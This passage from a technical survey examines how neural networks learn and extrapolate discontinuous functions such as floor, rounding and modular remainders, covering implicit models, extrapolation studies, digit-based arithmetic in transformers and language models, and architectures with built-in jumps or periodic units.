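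Outside the interval from 0 to 1, the implicit models often continued the nearest piece in a straight line. When that piece was flat, this meant staying at the same level, as an explicit ReLU network with a flat tail does. Florence and colleagues show these results in graphs and don't report errors outside the interval.

Another experiment tested a discontinuous rule with many inputs. A simulated particle in N dimensions had to move to one goal and then to another. A scripted controller output the first goal as the target position until the particle came within a fixed radius of that goal, then switched to the second. The models learned to imitate this controller from 2,000 demonstrations. Their inputs were the particle's position and velocity and the positions of the two goals, or 64 numbers when N = 16.

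Implicit models succeeded in 95% of trials in up to 16 dimensions, while explicit models trained with squared error reached that rate in up to 8. A rule that copied the action from the nearest demonstration worked well only in one dimension. The test goals were new but came from the same range as the training goals, so the experiment measures performance inside the training range. The 2,000 demonstrations are sparser in higher dimensions, so the models have to generalise over longer distances.

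The controller gives one correct action in each situation, so the task avoids several complications of real robotics. But the models compared differ in more than their form. The implicit models used Langevin sampling, a search guided by the gradient of the energy, and had different regularisation, batch sizes and training lengths. The search mattered a great deal, because implicit models with the simpler random search failed beyond 5 dimensions.

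Florence and colleagues also compared the models on robot tasks. The scores below are average success rates, with partial credit in some tasks:

| Task | Implicit | Explicit, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: push a block to one goal | 100% | 98.3% |
| Simulated: push a block to two goals in turn | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| Simulated: scoop particles with two arms | 78.2% | 63.9% |
| Real: push a red block, then a green one | 85.0% | 35.0% |
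| Real: insert a block with 1 mm tolerance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Real: sort eight blocks by colour | 48.3% | 19.6% |

Each real-robot result comes from 60 trials divided among three separately trained models. The differences in these results are large, but the tasks combine jumps with camera images, contact and human demonstrations, so the table does not show how much each factor contributes.

### Disputed reasons for the advantage

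Human demonstrations are often multimodal, meaning that they contain several good actions for the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A model trained with squared error learns the average of these actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) explains that this average is typically not a valid action. An implicit model can choose one of the actions instead, which would give it an advantage even if no jump were involved.

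A later paper, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), found that multimodality explains less of the advantage of generative policies over regression than many researchers had assumed. Generative policies, which turn random noise into an action, performed differently from regression only on tasks that demand high precision. To remove any remaining multimodality, the researchers collected new demonstrations from a trained generative policy that always started from zero noise, so each situation had a single action. Generative policies still outperformed regression on some tasks.

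This control probably removed true jumps as well, because a policy that starts from fixed noise and uses a continuous network is a continuous function of the situation, although it may be very steep. If so, the remaining advantage on those tasks came from neither multimodality nor jumps. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* likewise found little multimodality in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where ordinary regression was competitive.

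Some of Florence and colleagues' results also point to other causes. In one experiment, networks predicted the coordinates of a green dot in an image. Each image had only one correct answer and the target function had no jumps, yet with few training examples the implicit model's squared error was 10 to 100 times lower than the explicit model's. On the real robot, the difference was largest in the insertion task, which requires the most precision. That fits the pattern in *Much Ado About Noising*, although the task also requires abrupt changes of action.

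Twelve of their simulated tasks used demonstrations from a continuous network, so the target had no true jumps. The explicit model had the higher average score in nine of them, as one would expect if jumps were the main reason for the implicit models' success. However, this is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen the implicit models' settings for other tasks, which made those models perform somewhat worse on these twelve.

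*Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods* (Qi, Sun and Zhang, 2024), a small study, again suggests that the search method matters. In a simulation, a rolling pin had to move down onto a piece of dough and then switch to rolling it back and forth. On ten new arrangements, an explicit model scored 0.48 and an implicit model with a gradient-free search scored practically the same, 0.50, while an implicit model with Langevin sampling scored 0.65.

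The particle task is therefore the clearest evidence that implicit models help with jumps in particular. The robot results show that implicit models can outperform regression by a wide margin, but not why.

### The identity function and x² outside the training range

Small networks can extrapolate badly even when the target is a straight line. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), Trask, Hill and colleagues trained networks to return their input unchanged, using inputs from −5 to 5, and tested them on inputs from −20 to 20. Each network had three hidden layers of eight units, and the researchers averaged the errors of 100 networks for each type of unit.

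The networks learned the identity function inside the training range, but their errors rose steeply above and below it. Sigmoid and tanh networks failed consistently. Networks with PReLUs, which are ReLUs with a trainable slope for negative inputs, did somewhat better because training made these units almost linear.

ReLU networks can represent the identity function exactly, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for every x, so their failure is not due to an inability to represent it. The training data covered both directions from zero, as Xu and colleagues' theorem on linear targets requires, but the theorem gives no guarantee for hidden layers of eight units.

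Trask and colleagues found a similar contrast when networks had to pick out two quantities from a list of numbers and add them. On their error scale, 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. The best ordinary network scored 0.2 inside the training range and 42.6 outside it. A purely linear model scored 0.0 in both cases. The ordinary network used ReLU6 units, which stop rising at 6, so its output could not keep growing as the inputs grew.

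These results matter for the floor function because floor(x) is the line x minus the fractional part of x. A network that does not continue the line beyond its training range will drift away from floor(x) there, however well it learned the individual steps.

The type of unit determines how a network departs from a curved target. Rocha and colleagues compared networks of 64 ReLU, sigmoid or GELU units, trained on x² from −3 to 3 and tested from −6 to 6. All three fitted the curve almost exactly within the training range and diverged from it immediately outside that range.

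The ReLU network continued in a straight line. If its slope at x = 3 matches the slope of x², which is 6, the line is 6x − 9. It gives 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36, and 591 at x = 100, where the target is 10,000. The sigmoid network curved towards constant values. The GELU network stayed closest to x² up to the edge of the test range, so a test that stopped at 6 would rank it first without showing that it grows linearly further out.

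On a staircase function, a good result just outside the training range could be equally misleading, because a network that keeps outputting the value of the last plateau has no error until the next jump.

### Drift towards a constant

Networks with many inputs can behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied image and text models on inputs that differed from their training data, such as noisy photographs, drawings or reviews by different writers. As the inputs became less like the training data, the models' predictions tended to move towards a single constant.

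This constant was close to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction that ignores the input. Under squared error, it is the average of the training targets. In classification, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. Its score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant as this score rose. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

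In models that predicted both a mean and a variance, the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift can't be explained by all outputs getting smaller. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where the weights respond mainly to a small set of directions that the training data occupy. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that lie partly outside those directions, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which do not depend on the input. The output they calculated for a zero signal in a late layer was close to the optimal constant.

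Drift to a constant and linear growth are compatible because an input can move away from the training data in different ways. A single number such as x can only become larger or smaller. An image can become noisy or rotated without its pixel values becoming unusually large, and the signals it produces in the network can then lie outside the directions to which the weights respond. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, so it does not cover inputs that grow without limit.

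The networks in that analysis have ReLU units and, in the basic case, no biases. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. The output can therefore be close to zero for an unfamiliar input of ordinary size and still grow in proportion to the input's size as that input is scaled up. Classification outputs cannot keep growing this way because probabilities cannot exceed 1, and normalisation layers can also prevent growth.

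Rocha and colleagues consider the drift in some respects more dangerous than linear growth, because a value in the middle of the usual range attracts less suspicion than one that is obviously too large.

### A staircase outside the training range

None of these experiments trained a network on floor(x) or round(x) and measured its error outside the training range. Morrow and colleagues measured errors on a step function only inside the training range. Florence and colleagues plotted continuations of functions with jumps but did not measure their errors. The extrapolation tests of Trask and colleagues and Rocha and colleagues used targets without jumps, and Rocha and colleagues used their fifty-tooth sawtooth only in an argument, without measurements. Without direct evidence, the implications of these findings for a staircase function have to be calculated.

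The comparison uses the earlier example, with 100 training points from 0 to 9.9 and a test at x = 100. The correct answers are 100 for floor(x) and 0 for {x}. The first row repeats the result for the smallest-penalty network.

| Continuation | Output for floor(x) | Error | Output for {x} | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the last two examples | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Average of the training targets | 4.5 | 95.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
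| Implicit model with restricted candidates | at most 9.45 | at least 90.55 | −0.045 to 0.945 | at most 0.945 |

The last row follows from Florence and colleagues' method, which typically restricts the candidates to the range of the training outputs, plus 5% of that range on each side. For the floor function, the training outputs run from 0 to 9, so the model can never return a value above 9.45. Although an implicit model can jump, this one cannot reach the next step, at 10. Widening the range would permit higher outputs, but the training examples still would not determine which of them is correct.

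A constant prediction works much better for the fractional part than for the floor function. The fractional part takes the same values in every interval, so the training average remains a reasonable guess at any distance from the training range, although it gives no information about the particular input. Outside that range, the floor function takes values that never occurred in training, and the error of the average grows with each jump. Kang and colleagues state their hypothesis for cases where the distribution of correct answers changes little, a condition that the fractional part meets over whole intervals but the floor function does not.

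If x is the network's only input, the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe can have little effect, and a ReLU network's output must eventually follow a straight line. A network that reads whole degrees from photographs of a thermometer could show either behaviour. If the photograph is heavily blurred, the network might report something close to the average training temperature. A clear photograph of a temperature higher than any in the training set would look familiar in most respects but have a new correct answer, and Kang and colleagues' experiments do not predict the output in that case.

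## Experiments with remainders and the rounding of written numbers

The networks discussed so far received a number as a magnitude, but a network can also receive it as a string of digits or as a single symbol, which changes the task. To round a string of digits, the network reads one digit and perhaps carries, so it no longer has to fit a jump on the number line.

### Rounding a string of digits

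To round a whole number to the nearest thousand, one looks at the hundreds digit. The thousands digit stays the same if the hundreds digit is 4 or less and goes up by 1 if it is 5 or more. The last three digits become zeros, so 2,499 becomes 2,000 and 2,500 becomes 3,000.

These two inputs differ by 1 and their outputs differ by 1,000, so a continuous function of the magnitude must have a slope of 1,000 between them. As strings, the inputs differ in three of their four digits, and the hundreds digit alone determines which way to round, so a table with one entry for each of the ten possible digits covers every case. If the network receives each digit as a separate symbol, the codes for 4 and 5 are far apart, and a continuous network can represent the table exactly, as it can any function on a finite grid.

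Writing x in digits already introduces the jumps, before the network receives its input. The hundreds digit, for example, is floor(x/100) mod 10, which is a discontinuous function of x. A sensor that measures a voltage still needs a discontinuous converter to turn its reading into digits.

The remaining difficulty is carrying. To round 9,996 to the nearest ten, one adds 1 to the tens digit because the units digit is 6. The tens digit is 9, so it becomes 0 and 1 carries to the hundreds. The same happens in the hundreds and the thousands, giving 10,000. But 9,994 rounds to 9,990, so changing the last digit of the input from 4 to 6 changes the length of the answer and every digit except the final zero.

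Long carries are rare in random data. Of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, only the five from 9,995 to 9,999 become 10,000 when rounded to the nearest ten. Each additional 9 that a carry must pass through makes it ten times rarer. A network can therefore do well on random test numbers and still fail on long carries.

A language model normally writes an answer from left to right, so the first digit it writes must already include any carry that reaches it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Number Cookbook* that determining this carry rarely requires looking far ahead when adding two numbers. The next column never produces a carry if its digits add up to 8 or less, and always produces one if they add up to 10 or more. A total of 9, which occurs in one column in ten for random digits, makes the carry depend on the column after that. In the sum 44,445 + 55,556 = 100,001, the carry from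 the units passes through four such columns. A 9 in the input has the same effect when rounding.

### The order in which networks learn digits

People add from right to left because carries move in that direction, but networks can learn the digits in the opposite order. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers between 0 and 999, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1,740. The networks learned the thousands digit first and then worked down towards the units, even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units.

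The thousands digit of the sum depends mainly on the size of the four numbers, so the hundreds digit of any one of them gives some information about it. The units digit of the sum is the remainder modulo 10 of the sum of the four units digits. If three of these are random, the fourth alone gives no information about the result. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same is true of every digit of the answer below the thousands. An input digit gives information about the answer digit in its own column only if the carry out of that column is also known. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network gets information about this carry by learning the higher digits.

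To test the idea, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits, and error rates on those digits stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing. The random answers might have disrupted training, so the researchers also trained networks on correct answers but ignored errors in the thousands digit. Error rates on the lower digits again stayed at the level of guessing.

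This order resembles spectral bias, because the leading digit changes slowly as the sum grows while the units digit changes at every step. But networks trained to multiply a long number by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends at once. The units digit of that answer depends on only two input digits.

### Remainders on a circle

The units digit of a sum is a remainder, and researchers often study remainders separately by training networks to add two numbers modulo p. The network receives each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate symbol and learns a vector, or list of coordinates, for it. The vectors start out random, so the network has to learn from examples how the numbers are related, including that 7 comes after 6.

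Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on this task with p = 59. The learned vectors usually placed the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. With p = 12, such a network can compute 8 + 6 as follows:

1. Place each number at an angle of 30° times its value. The number 8 lies at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 lies at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).
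2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°. The network can find this point by multiplying and adding coordinates. The horizontal coordinate is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the vertical one is (−0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87.
3. Give each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its point and the result. The number 2, at 60°, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins, so the answer is 2.

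The network needs no steep ramp to wrap from 11 to 0, because the two numbers are adjacent on the circle. The only discontinuous step is choosing the highest score, as in the implicit models that choose the output with the lowest energy.

With 59 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.994, so a small error could change the choice. The trained networks used several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. On one of them, 0 and 1 were 17 places apart. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

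That network had a simplified form of attention, which made multiplying coordinates difficult. Instead of the clock method, it used the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies at 210°, half of 420°, so its direction identifies the sum. This method, which the researchers call Pizza, needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute exactly. It fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

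*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why gradient descent finds circles. Adding a fixed number modulo p moves every number the same distance around the circle. A wave shifted this way keeps its frequency, so each frequency in a unit's weights grows almost independently at the start of training. Stronger frequencies grow faster, so a small random advantage can let one dominate the unit. Weight decay shrinks the units in which no frequency grows quickly enough.

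Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by training a network on 80% of all pairs of numbers. They gave a tenth of the training pairs random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers and got none of the test pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it learned the rule and did not memorise the random answers, but with 0.001 it learned nothing useful.

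The test pairs in these experiments are new combinations of 59 numbers that all appear in the training data. The network would give no meaningful answer for a 60th number, because that number's vector would still be random. The task also has no hidden multiplier, unlike the problem ax mod p, in which the gradients contain almost no information about a.

### Adding many numbers modulo q

These networks easily learn to add two numbers modulo q, but adding dozens is still hard. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, attribute the difficulty to the number of wraparounds. Networks learn ordinary addition easily, but the remainder is a sawtooth function of the sum, dropping each time the sum passes a multiple of q. For N numbers drawn at random from 0 to q − 1, this happens about N/2 times on average, or 32 times for 64 numbers.

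Their method reduces this number during training by sometimes using a larger modulus, Kq. Each training answer is the remainder modulo Kq with probability r, and otherwise the remainder modulo q. For example, 8, 6, 11 and 9 add up to 34. Modulo 12, this sum wraps around twice and leaves 10. With K = 4, the larger modulus is 48, so the sum doesn't wrap around and the answer is 34. The researchers tried values of K from 4 to 9 and of r from 0.1 to 0.4.

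In the largest experiments, the circles are built into the network. A four-layer transformer receives each number as a position on two circles, one for q and one for Kq, and outputs a position on each. After training, the researchers read the answer from the circle for q and discard the output on the other.

An earlier method by Saxena and colleagues changes the inputs instead. It sets many of the numbers to zero during training, which lowers the average number of wraparounds by about a third. But the test inputs contain few zeros. With 64 numbers and a large modulus, only about 7% of training examples have no zeros, compared with nearly all test examples. The auxiliary modulus avoids this mismatch because it changes only the answers.

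The table compares the two methods when both use the circular representation. The exact score is the percentage of answers that are correct after rounding to the nearest whole number. The approximate score is the percentage of answers whose error, measured around the circle, is within 5% of the modulus.

| Numbers added | Modulus q | Training examples | Type of score | Auxiliary modulus | Sparse inputs |
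|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 257 | 1 million | exact | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| 64 | 433 | 1 million | exact | 53.8% | 11.4% |
| 128 | 974,269 | 1 million | approximate | 97.0% | 9.5% |
| 128 | 974,269 | 10 million | approximate | 100.0% | 93.9% |

The approximate scores are much more lenient. With a modulus of 974,269, an answer can be wrong by up to 48,713 and still count, so random guessing would score 10%. The sparse method's 9.5% therefore means that it had learned essentially nothing from a million examples. (The paper's abstract gives the last three distinct figures, 97.0%, 9.5% and 93.9%, for 64 numbers and a tenth as many examples, but its results table gives them for the settings above.)

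The advantage of the auxiliary modulus depends on other training choices. Kikuchi and colleagues also compared the methods in 16 versions of the network that added 8 numbers modulo 97, with each number represented as a separate symbol. The auxiliary modulus did better in 14 of them. In the other two, the sparse method scored 97.2% against 17.5% and 98.5% against 14.2%. Its 98.5% was the highest score of either method in any version. Those two versions used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, whereas the main comparison did not.

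The evidence that wraparounds cause the difficulty is also indirect. With K = 4 and r = 0.3, the method lowers the average number of wraparounds by only 22.5%, less than the sparse method does. Kikuchi and colleagues leave the relationship between the number of wraparounds and accuracy for future work. The larger modulus may also help by making the answers more informative. An answer of 34 modulo 48 determines the answer 10 modulo 12 and shows that the sum has passed two multiples of 12.

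In all these tests, the sums had the same number of terms and the same modulus as in training, so the results concern learning inside the training range.

### Tests of language models

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which can contain several digits. Yang and colleagues describe models that divide a number from the left into groups of three digits. Such a model splits 2499 into 249 and 9, but 12499 into 124 and 99. Rounding either number to the nearest thousand depends on its hundreds digit, which is in the middle of a token in 2499 and at the end of one in 12499. The researchers trained models with 0.9 billion parameters on addition and multiplication, using tokens of one, two or three digits. One-digit tokens gave the best results, both for numbers of the trained lengths and for longer ones.

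A model may also apply the wrong rounding rule. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report a test in which models had to round numbers to a given number of significant figures. One question asked for 93786.33378597 to two significant figures and offered the choices 94000, which is correct, and 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places. The smallest models scored about 50%, as random guessing would. In most model families, the larger models scored much lower because they consistently chose the answer rounded to decimal places.

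These larger models could recognise a rounded number, but they confused one kind of rounding with another. Worked examples in the prompt made the results worse. Not every family of models declined as size increased. Two stayed near 50%, and Google's PaLM models got worse at first but recovered strongly at the largest size. The test offered only two choices, so it did not measure whether a model could round a number itself.

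In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested models on number tasks that included rounding to significant figures. They used 1,000 questions for each task and length of number, and allowed no tools or written reasoning. They judged the models' rounding unsatisfactory. GPT-4o got more than 90% of individual digits right for whole numbers of up to 31 digits, but this measure gives partial credit for wrong answers.

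Floor division, which divides one whole number by another and rounds down, was difficult even with short numbers. Llama 3.1 8B got 19% of these questions right with numbers of up to four digits and 1% with five to eight digits. It scored 95% and 38% on addition with numbers of the same lengths. GPT-4o scored 1% on remainders of six-digit numbers.

Llama 3.1 8B did much better at remainders after training to follow a procedure written as program code and write out every step. It scored 67% with six digits and 43% with seven, compared with 8% and 5% after training to answer directly, so practice on the task does not explain the improvement. But writing the steps took about 17 times as long, and eight-digit problems exceeded the limit of 2,000 tokens.

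These scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier and do not describe current ones. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that partly learned skills still interfere with one another in modern language models, but they tested this on word problems with added clauses, not on rounding.

A model that can run code can have a program round a number instead of doing it itself. The result then depends on the program's conventions. For example, Python's built-in `round` function turns 2.5 into 2 because it rounds ties to the nearest even number.

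### Longer numbers and larger numbers

If a model is trained on numbers of up to eight digits, all of its training numbers are below 100 million. A nine-digit number is both larger and longer than any of them. Predicting correctly on inputs longer than those in training is called length extrapolation.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers with about 100 million parameters on numbers of one to eight digits, then tested them on longer ones. Models that used rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding where each token is in the text, added eight-digit numbers with nearly 100% accuracy but nine-digit numbers with 0%. Their answers were off in length by about one digit on average, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to avoid answers of more than eight digits. Models with two other ways of handling position did better on longer numbers.

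The researchers explain the failure by noting that two rules fit the training data equally well. One adds numbers of any length digit by digit, and the other does the same but limits the answer to lengths seen in training. Range extrapolation has the same problem, since the floor function and a version of it capped at 9 agree on every input below 10.

The drop is sometimes more gradual. In another of the paper's experiments, models of the same size, also trained on up to eight digits, scored 98% on nine-digit additions and 32% on ten-digit ones. Writing the digits in reverse order raised these scores to 100% and 80%. Yang and colleagues attribute most of this benefit to digits in the same column being easier to match, because adding leading zeros to shorter numbers helped about as much. They did not compare scores within and beyond the trained length for rounding, floor division or remainders.

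The comparison with range extrapolation fails in several respects:

- **The rule repeats.** A longer number contains the same ten digits, and the rule for carrying is the same in every column. A model that has learned to apply this rule in any position can handle lengths it has never seen. A ReLU network that receives the magnitude cannot do this, because it has no steps beyond its last breakpoint.
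- **The errors differ.** On the number line, the error of a network that stays on the last plateau grows by only 1 at each jump. A model that rounds 123,456,789 to the nearest ten but leaves out one digit might answer 12,345,679, which is about ten times too small.
- **A number can be larger without being longer.** If the training numbers run from 1,000 to 4,999, then 7,312 is outside the training range but has a familiar length. The model has seen the digit 7 in other positions but never in the thousands, so it must apply what it has learned about that digit in a new place.

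## Experiments with networks given jumps, periods or comparisons

Writing a number in digits builds a repeating rule into the input. Researchers have also built jumps and periods into networks that receive numbers as plain magnitudes. These experiments test the earlier explanations. If errors near a jump come from the network's continuity, a network with a built-in jump should do better there. Supplying the period should remove errors outside the training range if they come from the lack of a repeating pattern.

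### Floor units and their zero gradients

The most direct change is to use floor(x) as an activation function. A single unit then computes it exactly for every real number, so neither the half-jump bound nor the straight tail applies.

Shen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width*, prove that networks mixing floor units with ReLUs are also very efficient at approximating continuous functions. Suppose the target has d inputs between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most λ. For any whole numbers N and L, a network of width max(d, 5N + 13) and depth 64dL + 3 has a maximum error of at most

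3λ√d · N^(−√L).

With ten inputs and N = 10, raising L from 4 to 16 makes the network about four times as deep and cuts this bound from 0.095λ to 0.00095λ. For ReLU networks, the nearly optimal rate is proportional to (NL)^(−2/d), so the same increase in L reduces the error by only about 24%.

Networks with floor units are hard to train. If a unit computes floor(wx + b), a tiny change in w or b leaves the output the same for almost every input, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent doesn't change w or b. Shen and colleagues call standard stochastic gradient descent infeasible for their networks. They suggest trying search methods that don't need gradients, or the methods used to train networks whose weights and signals are rounded to save memory.

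### Training through a rounding step

One such method is the straight-through estimator. The network rounds when it computes its output, but the training algorithm treats the rounding step as if it had slope 1.

Suppose a model computes floor(wx) with w = 1.45, and its only training example is x = 1.5 with target 3. The output is floor(2.175) = 2, so the error is −1. The true derivative with respect to w is zero, but the estimator replaces the gradient with the error times x, which is −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, each update raises w by 0.15, to 1.60, 1.75, 1.90 and then 2.05. The output is then floor(3.075) = 3, which matches the target, and training stops.

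Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested this idea under the name "forward-only" update. Their target multiplied the inputs by hidden weights, added the products and a constant, and rounded the sum down to the nearest of a fixed list of levels, with 55 jumps in all. The levels were known. They compared several ways of learning the target:

| Method | Result |
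|---|---|
| True gradient through the known steps | No learning, because the gradient is zero |
| A steep sigmoid in place of each known step | Slow training that sometimes failed completely |
| ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 units | Reasonable fit, inaccurate at the jumps |
| Classifier with one class per step | Blurred boundaries between steps |
| Forward-only update through the known steps | Best accuracy, shortest training and cheapest predictions |

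The sigmoid version failed when training started on a wide plateau, where the smoothed steps were almost as flat as the real ones. The forward-only results come from 5,000 training steps, half as many as for the other methods.

Earlier researchers proved that the forward-only update converges in a number of steps proportional to the square of the known function's steepest slope. A staircase is infinitely steep at its jumps, so this guarantee does not cover the experiment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also leave deeper networks to future work.

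The ordinary network was inaccurate specifically near the jumps, which supports the view that these errors come from its lack of a built-in jump. But the successful model already contained the full staircase function and had to learn only the weights in front of it. With the right weights it would be correct for any input, though the published plots show only the middle of the range.

The estimator can also remove a useful gradient. If a network computes the fractional part of wx as wx − floor(wx), the true derivative with respect to w is x everywhere between the jumps. But the estimator treats floor as having a slope of 1, so the two terms contribute x and −x, which cancel.

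### Layers that learn the size of a jump

Della Santa and Pieraccini (2023), in *Discontinuous Neural Networks and Discontinuity Learning*, keep an ordinary activation function f and add a jump to it. Each unit computes

f(wx + b) + ε·H(wx + b),

where H(z) is 0 for negative z and 1 otherwise. The jump occurs at x = −b/w and has height ε, which training can adjust because the output changes whenever H is 1. The position is harder to learn. H has zero slope on both sides of the jump, so gradients for w and b come only through f.

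When f is ReLU, subtracting the ordinary unit ReLU(x − 3) from the same unit with a jump added leaves a step at x = 3. Nine such pairs, with steps at the integers 1 to 9, reproduce the floor function exactly for 0 ≤ x < 10.

Della Santa and Pieraccini trained 69 network designs on each of four functions of two inputs. The functions' values lay roughly between −2 and 6, and each dataset had 10,000 points, 3,000 of them for testing. The median test error was 0.027 for the function that jumped across a line, 0.003 for a short cut, 0.070 for two curves and 0.043 for a circle. For the short cut, the mean error was over seven times the median, so some designs did much worse than most. All the networks tested had jumps, so these figures do not measure an improvement over continuous networks.

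The networks located the true jumps well but added many others. For the function with one short cut, a network divided the square into more than 100 regions, most of them separated by negligible jumps. The researchers therefore ranked each jump by its height times the change in output from removing it, and kept only the highest-ranked. The user chooses how many to keep. The network selected for the circle needed three jumps.

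They also tested the method on the density of acetone, which jumps where the liquid boils but changes continuously at high temperature and pressure. They joined published measurements into a piecewise-linear function and trained a network on samples from it. The average error was 0.0048 on a normalised scale, and the strongest jumps in the network followed the boiling curve closely.

All the test points came from the training region. A ReLU network with added jumps still has finitely many linear pieces, so if it has a single input, its output must follow a straight line far enough outside that region. The nine-step network outputs 9 at x = 100, as would a network with ramps instead of jumps.

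### A separate network for each piece

Another approach avoids training through a jump altogether. Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2021), in *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions*, train the parts of a discontinuous model separately:

1. Divide the training inputs into groups of nearby points.
2. Train a separate continuous network on each group.
3. For every training input, record which network has the smallest error.
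4. Train a classifier to predict the best network from the input.
5. For a new input, apply a threshold to the classifier's scores and use the network it selects.

The threshold makes the output jump, but no gradient has to pass through it.

In synthetic tests of partitioned models, the target alternated between two formulas according to the remainder of a weighted sum of the inputs. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, a partitioned model with 400 parts had an average error only 0.3% lower than an ordinary network's. With noisier data and more examples, the difference reached 15%. The partitioned models were at a disadvantage because their hidden layers kept random weights and only the last layer was trained.

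These gains are weak evidence that the partition itself helped. In one test with a single input, the algorithm produced only one part, so nothing was divided, yet the error was still 12% lower than the ordinary network's. In a similar test with 800 parts, the error was 2% higher than the ordinary network's.

A finite partition, like the added jumps, does not create new steps far from the data. If the classifier is a ReLU network with one input, its scores eventually become linear as the input moves away from the data, so the model ends up using one part's formula for all further inputs.

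### Sharpening a jump with sine waves

Davis, Motamed and Runborg (2026), in *Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions*, build jumps from sine units. Their main example is the sign function, which is −1 for negative x, 0 at zero and 1 for positive x. The network starts with f₁(x) = sin(πx/2), and each further layer adds a correction to the previous output:

f(x) → f(x) + sin(π·f(x))/π.

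Successive layers move a positive output below 1 up towards 1 and a negative output above −1 down towards −1. At x = 0.1, they give 0.156, 0.307, 0.568, 0.879, 0.997 and 1.000.

Every weight stays at or below π, but the slope at zero doubles with each layer. In a two-unit ReLU ramp, by contrast, the weights grow as the ramp narrows. Davis and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 2^(−L), where L is the number of layers, which matches the earlier relation between slope and error. The function remains continuous, so its maximum error beside the jump is still at least 1, half the jump's height.

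They also trained such networks, using a layer-by-layer algorithm instead of gradient descent. For each new layer, it draws the frequencies at random from a calculated distribution and then solves for the amplitudes. A network with a width parameter of 2, trained on 7,000 equally spaced points from −1 to 1, reached a mean squared error of 10^(−15) at layer 17. On 10,000 test points it was also accurate to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

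This accuracy applies to the grid, not the whole interval. The hand-built network with 17 layers has a slope of about 103,000 at zero, so its mean squared error over the interval is at least 0.000003. But if the nearest test points are 0.0001 from the jump, the ramp fits between them, and the error at every test point is practically zero. Davis and colleagues suggest that the trained network's error fell faster than predicted in the last layers because the algorithm found better frequencies. A ramp narrower than the grid spacing would produce the same effect.

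A second target was 1 + x to the left of zero and 1 + cos(πx) to the right. Even with 40 layers and a width of 40, the trained network's error fell more slowly than the theory allows. The researchers note that their proof assigns the jump to the deep layers and the smooth pieces to a shallow one, but their algorithm does not.

The construction fails outside the interval because its first layer's output repeats every 4 units. At x = 3 it outputs −1, although the sign of 3 is 1.

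For rounding, however, a repeating correction is useful. If we leave out the first sine and start from x itself, the correction

y → y − sin(2πy)/(2π)

moves every number towards the nearest whole number, except numbers exactly halfway between two. Starting from 14.37, it gives 14.254, 14.095, 14.006 and 14.000. Starting from 1,000,014.37, it gives the same fractional parts and ends at 1,000,014. This small variation on their recursion rounds correctly at any distance, apart from narrow ramps around the halfway points. It has no trained weights, and it works because the sine has a period of exactly 1.

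### Periodic units

If the period is not built in exactly, a network with periodic units can try to learn it. Ziyin and colleagues, who proved that ReLU and tanh networks cannot continue a periodic function, propose a unit called Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a.

The Snake activation is a straight line plus a wave, and its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative. Plain sine units can represent the same periodic functions, but they create many local minima, because shifting a unit's input by a full period doesn't change its output. In a Snake unit with input weight w, the wave has period π/(aw), so training can adjust the period through w even when a is fixed.

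Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough single layer of Snake units can approximate any periodic function with smooth pieces over the entire number line. The approximation converges uniformly if the function is continuous but only point by point if it has jumps, so narrow regions of large error remain near the jumps.

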